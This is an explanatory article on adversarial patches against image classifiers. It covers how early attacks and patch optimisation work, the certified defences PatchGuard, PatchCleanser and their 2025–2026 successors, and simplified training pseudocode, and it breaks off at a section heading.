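# Adversarial Patches Against Image Classifiers: From Pixel Optimisation to Image Generators

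## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and image generators

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker has designed to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer, whatever else the image shows. The attacker can change the pixels inside the region without limit but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Many patches are printable stickers. In the best-known demonstration, from *Adversarial Patch* (2017) by Brown, Mané and colleagues, a sticker on a table beside a banana made a model classify the image as a toaster. Researchers made the first patches by optimising pixel values directly, and many of them looked like coloured noise. Later researchers made patches with image generators, which are neural networks that produce synthetic pictures. They claim that these patches are stronger, look more natural and reveal more about what a model has learned.

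Most of this research concerns image classifiers, models that assign one label to a whole picture.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. Each value is an integer from 0 to 255, or the same value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes these values through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. A classifier trained on the standard ImageNet photograph collection outputs 1,000 logits.

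A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes assigns logits of 5 to banana, 3 to slug and 0 to toaster. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. If the toaster logit rises to 8 and the other two stay the same, toaster rises to about 95% and banana drops below 5%. An attacker can therefore change the classification by adding something that scores higher than the banana, without hiding the banana.

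Attackers work out what to add to an image using the same tools that are used to train the network. Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong; for classifiers it is usually $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. Attackers keep the weights fixed and change the image instead, either raising the loss for the correct class or lowering the loss for a class they choose. The gradient is reliable only for small steps, so most attacks take many steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

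### Small changes to every pixel

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported such examples for deep networks. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the classifier $f$ output that label:

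$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still 51% accurate when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

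Researchers usually limit the attacker with the L-infinity bound, $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which caps the change to each pixel value but not how many values change. With $\epsilon$ at 8 out of 255, an attacker may shift all 150,528 values by up to 8 levels but may not turn even one black pixel white.

So tight a cap still leaves a lot of room, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple argument why. Consider one weighted sum over $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The cap $\epsilon$ stays the same as images get larger, but $n$ does not. For illustration, with $\epsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and 150,528 inputs the sum grows by about 10.5, twice the gap between banana and toaster in the toy example. Deep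 networks are not linear, but the argument suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, this single step changed GoogLeNet's prediction from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives a targeted version, which subtracts the sign of the gradient of $J(x,t)$ to move the prediction towards a chosen class $t$. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) took many smaller steps and clipped the image to the permitted range after each one.

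Linearity may not fully explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists several competing explanations, including that networks rely on statistical regularities in the data that people do not use, and calls the question open. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

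### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. On ImageNet the error can be minor, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts a wrong class the attacker chose, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog, and is usually harder.

The ostrich pictures came from single-image attacks, which need a separate optimisation for each photograph. A universal attack uses one change for many images, including images that were not used to make it. An attacker can therefore add a universal noise pattern to a new photograph without further computation.

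White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with a downloaded classifier. Black-box attackers lack the weights, so against a commercial phone app, for example, they can at most submit pictures and read the outputs.

An attack transfers when it succeeds against a model that the attacker did not use to make it. Attackers can therefore target a black-box system by building the attack on a model of their own, though it may not transfer. Success rates vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues passed altered digits from one small network to another, the second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of them. The 87% came from two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting.

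### Two kinds of image generator

An attacker can also leave the pixels alone and adjust a network that produces them. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that compete during training. The generator takes a latent vector, a list of perhaps a hundred random numbers, and turns it into an image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training pushes the discriminator $D$ to tell them apart and the generator $G$ to defeat it:

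$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The word "adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. After training, users normally keep only the generator. Neighbouring latent vectors $z$ tend to give similar pictures, so a small change in $z$ may alter an object's shape or colour, whereas a small change in pixel space would only add grain. The generator is also differentiable, so a classifier's gradient can pass back through the generated image to the latent vector or the generator's weights.

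A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions, $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from the mixture. Here $t$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ increases. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps. A text prompt can steer every step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model, runs the process on a compressed version of the image and decodes it to pixels at the end. An attacker who wants an exact gradient must backpropagate through all the steps, which takes much more computation than the single pass a GAN needs.

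### Attacks that came before the patch

The December 2017 patch did not depend on the scene, worked at almost any position in the picture, and filled one contiguous region. Earlier attacks had some but not all of these properties.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced a single noise pattern that works across different images. The algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern does not change the label of an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that pushes that image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the total back to the permitted size. A pattern made from 10,000 images, which changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, changed the predicted label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on the network.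 A pattern made for the network VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks. But the pattern covers the whole image and has to line up with it pixel for pixel, so it cannot be placed in a scene as a physical object.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether such faint changes could survive outside a computer. They printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and classified the cropped photographs. The fast one-step method at $\epsilon = 16$ reduced accuracy to 36.4%, compared with 79.8% for photographs of unaltered prints. A more refined iterative method was much more effective on the digital files, where accuracy fell to 1.0%, but much less effective on paper, where accuracy was 60.0%. Printing and photography destroyed more of the effect when the pattern was finer. Some prints also fooled a phone app running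 a different model, but this was a demonstration and the success rate wasn't measured. The printed images lack all three properties of the patch, since each carries a change computed for that one picture and spread across all of it.

That fragility was partly due to the method. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports repeating the experiment on six images, with the loss computed from the model's outputs for photographed prints. Changes of at most 16 levels reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. In 2016, however, the practical lesson was that a physical attack needed bigger changes.

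Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, made bigger changes in a smaller area that same year. They optimised the colours of a pair of eyeglass frames, printed the frames and wore them in front of face recognition networks. Three of the researchers served as subjects, and in the untargeted version, called dodging, each escaped correct recognition at least 80% of the time. In the targeted version, impersonation, one man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, but another passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, treats the frames as the founding physical attack on face recognition and describes a successor in which a GAN learns from real eyeglass designs. The frames are a contiguous region with large changes inside it, but they lack the other two properties because each pair is made for one wearer's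 face and has to sit on the nose.

Road signs posed a harder problem because a moving camera sees them from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised one perturbation over many photographs of a stop sign, with artificial variations in brightness and position. They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changed pixels, to see where it concentrated. Then they confined it to those spots and printed it as black and white stickers resembling graffiti. One classifier misidentified the stop sign as the chosen target sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests by Lu and colleagues in which the stickers did not fool the object detectors of the time, though Eykholt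 and colleagues later extended their method to one detector. The stickers were separate pieces placed at positions chosen for one type of object, so there is no reason to expect them to work on a tabletop. In a side experiment, a single sticker caused a microwave to be classified as a phone. This was closer in form to a patch, but the attack was still a modification of that particular microwave.

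In October 2017, Jiawei Su and colleagues took the idea of changing a few pixels by a large amount to its limit. According to Brown and colleagues, altering one pixel of a 32 by 32 image, about 0.1% of the picture, was enough to fool a classifier on most images. Brown and colleagues describe the attack as white-box, but Wiyatno and colleagues list it as black-box because it uses a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error search, instead of gradients. The search has to find a new position and colour for every image, so the pixel depends on the scene and cannot be moved freely. A single pixel is also too small to hold a pattern that a camera could pick up.

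Nearly all of this work still assumed that people should not notice the attack, or should take it for something ordinary such as glasses or vandalism. Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption. They removed the cap $\epsilon$, replaced part of the image completely, and optimised the new content over random scenes and placements. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, note that a local change has to be large to succeed and is therefore easy to see. Brown and colleagues doubted that this would matter to attackers, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who did see the sticker might take it for art. Defences had concentrated on small changes, so a model trained to resist those could still be vulnerable to a large change in one place.

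## What control of one region gives the attacker and the defender

Brown and colleagues removed the cap on how far each pixel could change and limited the attacker by area instead. The usual formula for a patched image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $p$ is the content of the patch, and $m$ is a mask, an array the size of the image that is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The formula replaces the photograph's pixels inside the patch with the attacker's and leaves the rest unchanged. Notation varies between papers. Sharma and colleagues, for example, write $p$ for the mask and $\delta$ for the content.

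A 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image covers about 2% of the picture, or 3,072 of its 150,528 colour values. A patch attacker can change each of those values by up to 255 levels, whereas an L-infinity attacker with $\epsilon$ at 8 can change every value in the image, but by at most 8 levels. The largest possible total change is of the same order in both cases, about 0.8 million levels for the patch and 1.2 million for the L-infinity attack. The patch's changes are all in one place, so its pixels can form edges, shapes or a whole picture of an object.

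### Different attacks under one name

Results for adversarial patches often come from tests that differ, most importantly in how the patch is positioned. Some attackers optimise and test a patch at one fixed position, such as a corner. Others place it at random and report the average success rate. In the strictest setting, the attacker may try every position in every photograph and keep the most damaging one. If a patch fools a classifier at 30% of the positions in each photograph, its success rate is 30% with random placement and 100% when the attacker chooses the position.

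Research on provable defences uses the strict setting. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) defines this as a setting where the attacker may fill any square region of a permitted size. A 32 by 32 patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, and the attack succeeds if any one of them causes an error. The attacker also knows the model's weights and the defence, and may make a new patch for every photograph. A defence that holds under these conditions also holds against a universal patch at a random position, which is a much weaker attack.

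A patch in the background can only add evidence for a wrong class, while a patch on the main object also removes evidence for the correct one. LaVAN, a 2018 attack, used patches that covered about 2% of the image and kept them off the main object. Secondary accounts disagree about whether these patches still work when moved. Sharma and colleagues write that they were not robust to changes of location, whereas *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) describes them as working across arbitrary images and locations.

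Attackers can also use several patches at once, whereas most robustness proofs assume a single patch. Defenders usually plan for untargeted attacks, since these are easier for the attacker.

### Why a small region can decide the label

Most convolutional classifiers work in two stages. A stack of convolutional layers first turns the image into a coarse grid of features, where each grid position holds a list of numbers that describes the image around it. The network then averages these lists over all positions, a step called average pooling, and a final layer computes the logits from the average. Averaging and the final layer are both linear, so their order makes no difference:

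$$W\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\Big)+b \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(W u_i+b\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the feature list at position $i$, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the final layer. The logit for "toaster" is thus the average of $N$ local toaster logits, one for each position.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) used local logits to study what a patch does inside ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photographs. They traced these errors to two properties of the network.

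The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood, often 3 by 3, in the layer below. After two such layers, an output depends on 5 by 5 inputs, and the area keeps growing with depth. In ResNet-50 it reaches 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the input image, so a patch anywhere in the image can influence every position in the feature grid. It influences some positions more than others, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field have far more effect than pixels near the edge.

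The other property is that the network averages its local logits, so large values at some positions can outweigh smaller ones elsewhere. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, the patches raised the share of positions that favoured a wrong class from 15.3% to 56.4%. On average, about 44% of positions still favoured the correct class, yet the network misclassified 99.1% of the images because the patches produced extremely large local logits for the wrong class. If each position had counted as one vote, many of those images would probably have kept their correct label.

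Suppose a network averages local scores over 100 positions and a patch can affect 4 of them. At each of the other 96, the correct class leads the attacker's class by 3, for a total lead of 288. To win, the attacker's class must lead by an average of more than 72 at the 4 positions the patch controls. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to produce such a large lead, but averaging doesn't limit the score at any position, and an attacker with access to the network's gradients can search for pixels that produce one.

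Suppose the network clips every local lead at 10. The 4 positions then contribute at most 40 against 288, and the attack fails whatever the patch contains. To succeed, the patch would have to affect 24 positions (240 against 228). The guarantee also depends on strong evidence in the rest of the picture. If the correct class led by only 0.4 at each of the 96 positions, its total would be 38.4 and the attack could still succeed despite the clipping. Clipping doesn't protect a network with large receptive fields, because the patch affects all 100 positions and needs only a small lead at each. Receptive fields also give no useful bound for standard vision transformers, where information from all parts of the image can mix from the first layer on.

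### PatchGuard: limit the reach and delete the peak

Some early defences tried to recognise patches by their noisy appearance, but attackers who knew the method could get round them. A certified defence instead tries to prove, for each test image, that no patch of a stated size can change the correct label. The share of images for which the proof succeeds is the certified accuracy. This is a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack, because the proof can fail for an image even when no patch would work. The proof covers every possible patch content, so making a patch look like a flower rather than static does not help the attacker.

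PatchGuard starts with a network whose receptive fields are small. One version uses BagNet, an architecture that replaces many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions. These do not widen the receptive field, and in the version that Xiang and colleagues chose, each feature depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring receptive fields $s$ pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

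$$w=\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

positions along each axis. For illustration, a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel receptive field and a spacing of 8 pixels give a block of 6 by 6 positions. ResNet-50 has a spacing of 32 pixels, and for the same patch the formula gives 17, while the network's entire grid is only 7 positions wide.

PatchGuard then scores each class separately. It sets negative local logits to zero, because an attacker could otherwise use a large negative value to cancel the evidence for the correct class. It slides a window of $w$ by $w$ positions over the grid, removes the values in the window with the most evidence for that class, and adds up the rest. It predicts the class with the highest total.

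PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence for a class. A patch that creates a very high toaster score therefore gets its own window deleted, while one that scores low enough to avoid deletion adds too little evidence to matter. To prove this, let $t$ be the evidence for a wrong class outside the patch's window, which the attacker cannot change, and let $e$ be the evidence that the patch creates inside it. The deleted window contains evidence $e'$, which is at least $e$, so the remaining evidence $t+e-e'$ can never exceed $t$.

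The attacker can lower the correct class's score most by removing all of its evidence in the patch's window. PatchGuard then deletes a second window itself. If the correct class's remaining score still exceeds every rival's maximum score $t$, for every possible patch position, the image is certifiably safe. For example, suppose a grid has 100 positions, the correct class scores 3 and its only rival scores 1 at each position, and the window covers 4 positions. The rival can score at most 96. The correct class loses 4 positions to the patch and 4 to the deletion, which leaves it a score of 276, so no patch can change the result.

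De-randomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, limits how many votes a patch can change. It classifies many versions of the image, each showing only a narrow band of columns, and chooses the class with the most votes. A patch of width $m$ can overlap at most $m+s-1$ bands of width $s$. On a 299-pixel image with bands of 25 pixels, a 42-pixel patch (about 2% of the area) touches at most 66 of the 299 bands. Switching all 66 votes from the correct class to a rival would reduce the lead by 132, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 132 votes.

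Both approaches make the classifier much less accurate on ordinary photographs, because a 17-pixel square or a narrow band often contains too little to identify the object. With BagNet, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of unpatched ImageNet images correctly and certified 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. The corresponding figures for de-randomised smoothing were 44.4% and 14.0%.

### PatchCleanser: hide the patch twice

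*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the defence from the features to the pixels, so it works with any classifier. If the defender covers the whole patch with a blank square, a good classifier will usually still recognise what the photograph shows, but the defender does not know where the patch is.

PatchCleanser therefore prepares a set of masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch and 6 masks along each axis of a 224-pixel image, the masks start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide. The first mask along an axis covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers 33 to 96. A patch at pixels 32 to 63 fits under the first, and a patch one pixel further along fits under the second. In two dimensions this gives 36 square masks, each hiding about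 8% of the image.

The defence then goes through these steps:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks to the image in turn and records the classifier's 36 predictions. If they all agree, it returns that label and stops.
2. If they disagree, it notes the most frequent label and lists every mask that led to a different one. Xiang and colleagues call these predictions disagreers.
3. For each disagreer, it keeps the mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks on top of it. If all 36 new predictions agree with the disagreer, it returns the disagreer's label and stops. Otherwise it drops that disagreer.
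4. If no disagreer survives, it returns the most frequent label from the first round.

Suppose a dog wears a patch that makes the classifier predict "cat". Most of the 36 masks miss the patch, so most first-round predictions are "cat". The mask that covers the patch yields "dog", which is a disagreer. With the patch hidden, a second mask anywhere removes only a little more of the picture, so all 36 second-round predictions are "dog" and PatchCleanser returns "dog". Another mask might hide half of the dog but leave the patch exposed, and yield "fox". In its second round, one of the added masks covers the patch and changes the prediction to "dog", so the predictions no longer agree and PatchCleanser drops "fox".

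To certify an image, the defender takes the unpatched version with its known label and checks that the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including the 36 that use the same mask twice. If the classifier is right for all of them, the defence cannot return a wrong label for any patched version of that image, because the only three ways this could happen all lead to contradictions.

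The masked images in the first round cannot all receive the same wrong label, because one mask covers the whole patch. That masked image is identical to the clean photograph with the same mask applied, which the check has shown the classifier labels correctly.

The second round rejects any disagreeing prediction that is wrong. One of the 36 added masks covers the patch, so only clean parts of the photograph remain visible around the two masks. The classifier labels that image correctly too, so the second-round predictions cannot all agree on the wrong label.

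A wrong label also cannot win by default as the most frequent one. If it were the most frequent, the mask that covers the patch would be among the disagreers, because it gives the correct label. Its second-round images are all clean photographs under two masks, and they all get the correct label, so PatchCleanser would return that label before reaching the default.

The proof does not depend on the attacker's method, so it also covers an attacker who knows every mask in advance. It does require the true label, so a defender can use it to estimate how many images of a certain kind are safe, but not to guarantee the label of a new photograph.

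### Accuracy and patch size

The PatchCleanser experiments compared certified defences on ImageNet against one square patch at any position. ViT, in the last row, is a vision transformer.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
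| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.1–55.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.4–81.7 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| PatchCleanser with ViT | 83.8–84.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |

Clipped BagNet is the clipping defence from the worked example, which uses small receptive fields and limits each local value. With the vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified more images than any older defence classified correctly without an attack. Its clean accuracy was within about one point of the 84.8% that the same transformer reached without a defence.

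Larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the object. With a 64 by 64 patch, about 8% of the image, certified accuracy fell to 46.1%. With a 112 by 112 patch, a quarter of the image, it fell to 20.5%, although clean accuracy stayed above 80%. Having fewer classes also helps. On ImageNette, the vision transformer version certified 96.4% of images against a 2% patch, partly because a half-hidden object is easier to tell from nine other classes than from 999.

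PatchCleanser is slow. In its most accurate setting it took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for PatchGuard with BagNet. Using fewer and larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but also lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch to 44.3%. An attacker can make the defence slower still with a patch that causes many disagreements, which could force close to 1,300 classifier runs. Clean photographs usually need little more than the first round.

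A defence can certify more images if it only has to warn of an attack. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, raises an alarm when masked predictions disagree, without trying to recover the label. Xiang and colleagues tested it with the same masks and found up to 74.3% certified accuracy against a 2% patch, but only about 60% when they tuned it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy. An attacker can make such a system raise the alarm on every image, which is a serious failure in a driverless car with nobody to take over.

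### Results from 2025 and 2026

Four years later, *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give each image a single label, and extended it to photographs that contain several objects. *PatchDEMUX* treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and certifies the answers one by one.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest ImageNet result, with 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. It cites 82.4% and 64.9% for the strongest earlier defence built on a vision transformer. CertMask drops the second round of masking and uses more masks, arranged so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch ($k = 6$ in the main experiments). If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most frequent one.

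The argument for this rule has a gap, because the paper's four theorems deal with how many masks it takes to cover every patch position, and none of them shows that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose a patch fools the classifier under every mask except the 6 that cover it and one more that hides most of it. The correct label then appears 7 times, so the rule for a label that appears exactly 6 times no longer applies, and CertMask returns the most frequent label, which is wrong. Such a case seems likely, since a mask that hides most of a patch will often disable it. Without a proof that covers the vote, CertMask's 75.5% is not a proven figure like PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

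It is also doubtful that CertMask saves computation. Lyu and colleagues stress that its classifier runs grow in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grow with the square in the worst case. But CertMask needs many more masks. By their formula, covering every 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, which is close to the number of classifier runs PatchCleanser needs in its worst case with 36 masks.

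*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation. A deployed system may receive a photograph that already contains a patch, and PatchCleanser's test cannot certify such an input. If the patch has changed the label, the mask that covers it changes the label back, so the masked predictions cannot all agree with the original one. MRCert searches for one mask under which the prediction stays the same wherever the defence places three more. The first mask is meant to remove the existing patch, and the others allow for a second patch.

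Guarding against a second patch is useful even when the attacker has only one, because a second patch containing the original pixels, placed over the first, would restore the clean photograph. If no further patch can change the returned label, this one can't either, so the label must be the one that the defence gives to the clean photograph. That label can still be wrong if the classifier errs on the clean photograph.

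Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of the image. Of the patched photographs that the undefended classifier got wrong, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser from 2024, certified none of them, as the theory predicts. But PatchCURE recovered the correct label more often, on 67.6% of all the patched photographs compared with 62.4% for MRCert. With 32-pixel patches the gap widened, with PatchCURE at 62.2% and MRCert at 49.0%.

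In the standard test against a 32-pixel patch, MRCert also certified fewer clean images than PatchCURE (39.5% compared with 53.4%), while both kept clean accuracy at about 81%. Recent defences based on smoothing, which use vision transformers instead of older networks, certified about as many images as MRCert (38% to 41%) but classified only 69% to 71% of clean images correctly. Excluding CertMask, certified accuracy against a single 2% patch has therefore risen only a few points since 2021.

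Certifying an entire test set remains slow. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per image, and they put PatchCleanser at 38 to 40 hours.

### When the patch is larger, longer or not alone

All these proofs require an upper limit on the size of the patch. In the mask set described above, if the patch were only one pixel wider, at pixels 32 to 64, neither neighbouring mask would cover it completely, and the proof would no longer apply. Overestimating the size is much less harmful. In the PatchCleanser experiments, a defender who assumed four times the true area lost almost no clean accuracy, and certified accuracy declined gradually. The limit is hard to choose for a real camera, because a sticker of fixed size fills four times as much of the image when the camera is half as far away.

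The proofs also assume that everything outside the patch stays unchanged. A bright sticker could break this assumption by causing the camera to lower its exposure, which would darken the rest of the picture.

A square mask does not cover a long strip, so a defence must account for the patch's shape. Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to every rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image, including strips that run its full width. They showed that six rectangles, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels, can cover all such patches, and built masks for those six. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only squares.

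Two patches are harder to defend against than one patch of the same total area. PatchCleanser can handle two by treating every pair of masks as a single mask. Certification then has to check sets of four masks, and with 36 masks the number of combinations rises from 666 to 82,251. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares that each covered 1% of the image and 63.2% against one square that covered 2%, again on 500 images. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing defence they tested could certify a single image against two 48 by 48 patches, which together cover about 9% of the image.

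Khanal and colleagues tested their defence, Filtered-ViT, against up to four patches. It smooths suspicious areas with a median filter before applying the band or block method. The filter replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings and gives more weight to pixels that a saliency map marks as important. Filtered-ViT scored 53.2% on their measure of robust accuracy with one 1% patch and 46.3% with four. An earlier smoothing defence, Smoothed ViT, fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

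These figures are not certified accuracies, although the measure uses the vote margin from a certified method. Khanal and colleagues give no proof for several patches, and they placed the patches only in the corners, where they seldom cover the main object. The filter may even weaken the guarantee for a single patch. If the saliency map depends on the whole image, a patch can change the filtering elsewhere and so affect bands that do not contain it. It is also unclear why the reported clean accuracy falls from 85.1% with one patch to 79.8% with four, since clean accuracy is by definition measured on images without patches.

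## How the first patches were optimised

Brown and colleagues wanted a single patch that worked in any photograph and at different positions, sizes and angles. They achieved this by optimising the patch's average performance over random photographs and placements.

### Averaging over random views

The idea comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a small rotation or a change of distance, because the attacker has optimised them for one exact view. Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes the changes of view part of the optimisation. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and added noise, and looks for the altered image $x'$ with the best average result:

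$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the target class, $d$ measures how different the altered image looks from the original $x$ under the same transformation, and $\lambda$ weights that difference.

The average covers too many views to compute exactly, so at each step the program draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient through them and adjusts the image's pixels slightly. One step may suit only the views drawn for it, but over hundreds of steps these errors largely cancel out. The transformations have to be differentiable. Rotation and resizing are differentiable because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones.

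Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in this way and tested each under 1,000 new random views. The classifier Inception-v3 predicted the target class in 96.4% of the views on average. They then added the rendering of a three-dimensional object to the transformations and printed two objects in colour. The classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. Wider ranges of transformations generally required larger changes to the image. A patch attacker can already change the pixels inside the patch without limit, so a wider range probably requires a larger patch.

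### One training step

Brown and colleagues kept the average and dropped the distance $d$, since a patch does not have to resemble anything. Their operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes the result over the photograph $x$ at location $l$. The masking formula is the same as for a fixed patch, except that the mask turns, shrinks and moves with the patch.

The attacker looks for the patch that gives the target class the highest average log-probability:

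$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The average covers training photographs $x$, random rotations and sizes $t$, and random locations $l$. Athalye and colleagues averaged over views of one image. This objective also averages over photographs, which makes the patch universal. A pattern that works only beside a banana improves the objective little, because the next batch contains other scenes.

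The logarithm gives the most weight to photographs where the patch fails. Raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 10% in one of them adds 2.3 to the total, while raising it from 90% to 99% in a photograph where the patch already works adds less than 0.1.

Brown, Mané and colleagues, in *Code from Adversarial Patch*, give the program itself. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
patch = a grey square as large as the input image
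repeat 500 times (1,000 times for the five-model patch):
    for each model in the training set:
        draw a batch of photographs
        for each photograph:
            draw a scale from 0.1 to 1.0
            draw a rotation from -22.5 to +22.5 degrees
            draw a position where the scaled patch fits
            transform the patch and its circular mask
            overwrite the photograph inside the mask
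        clip all pixel values to the valid range
        loss = average of -log P(toaster | patched photograph)
        patch = patch - 5.0 * (gradient of loss for the patch)
```

When there are several models, each in turn updates the same patch, so a pattern that suits only one of them does not last.

The range of scales is wide. A disc whose diameter is a fraction $s$ of the image width covers $\pi s^2/4$ of the image, which is 0.8% at the smallest scale and 79% at the largest. Fewer than a third of the draws produce a patch that covers less than 10% of the image. According to a comment in the code, the wide range worked well in practice, but it also means that most of the training uses patches larger than an attacker would normally want.

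### What Brown and colleagues tested

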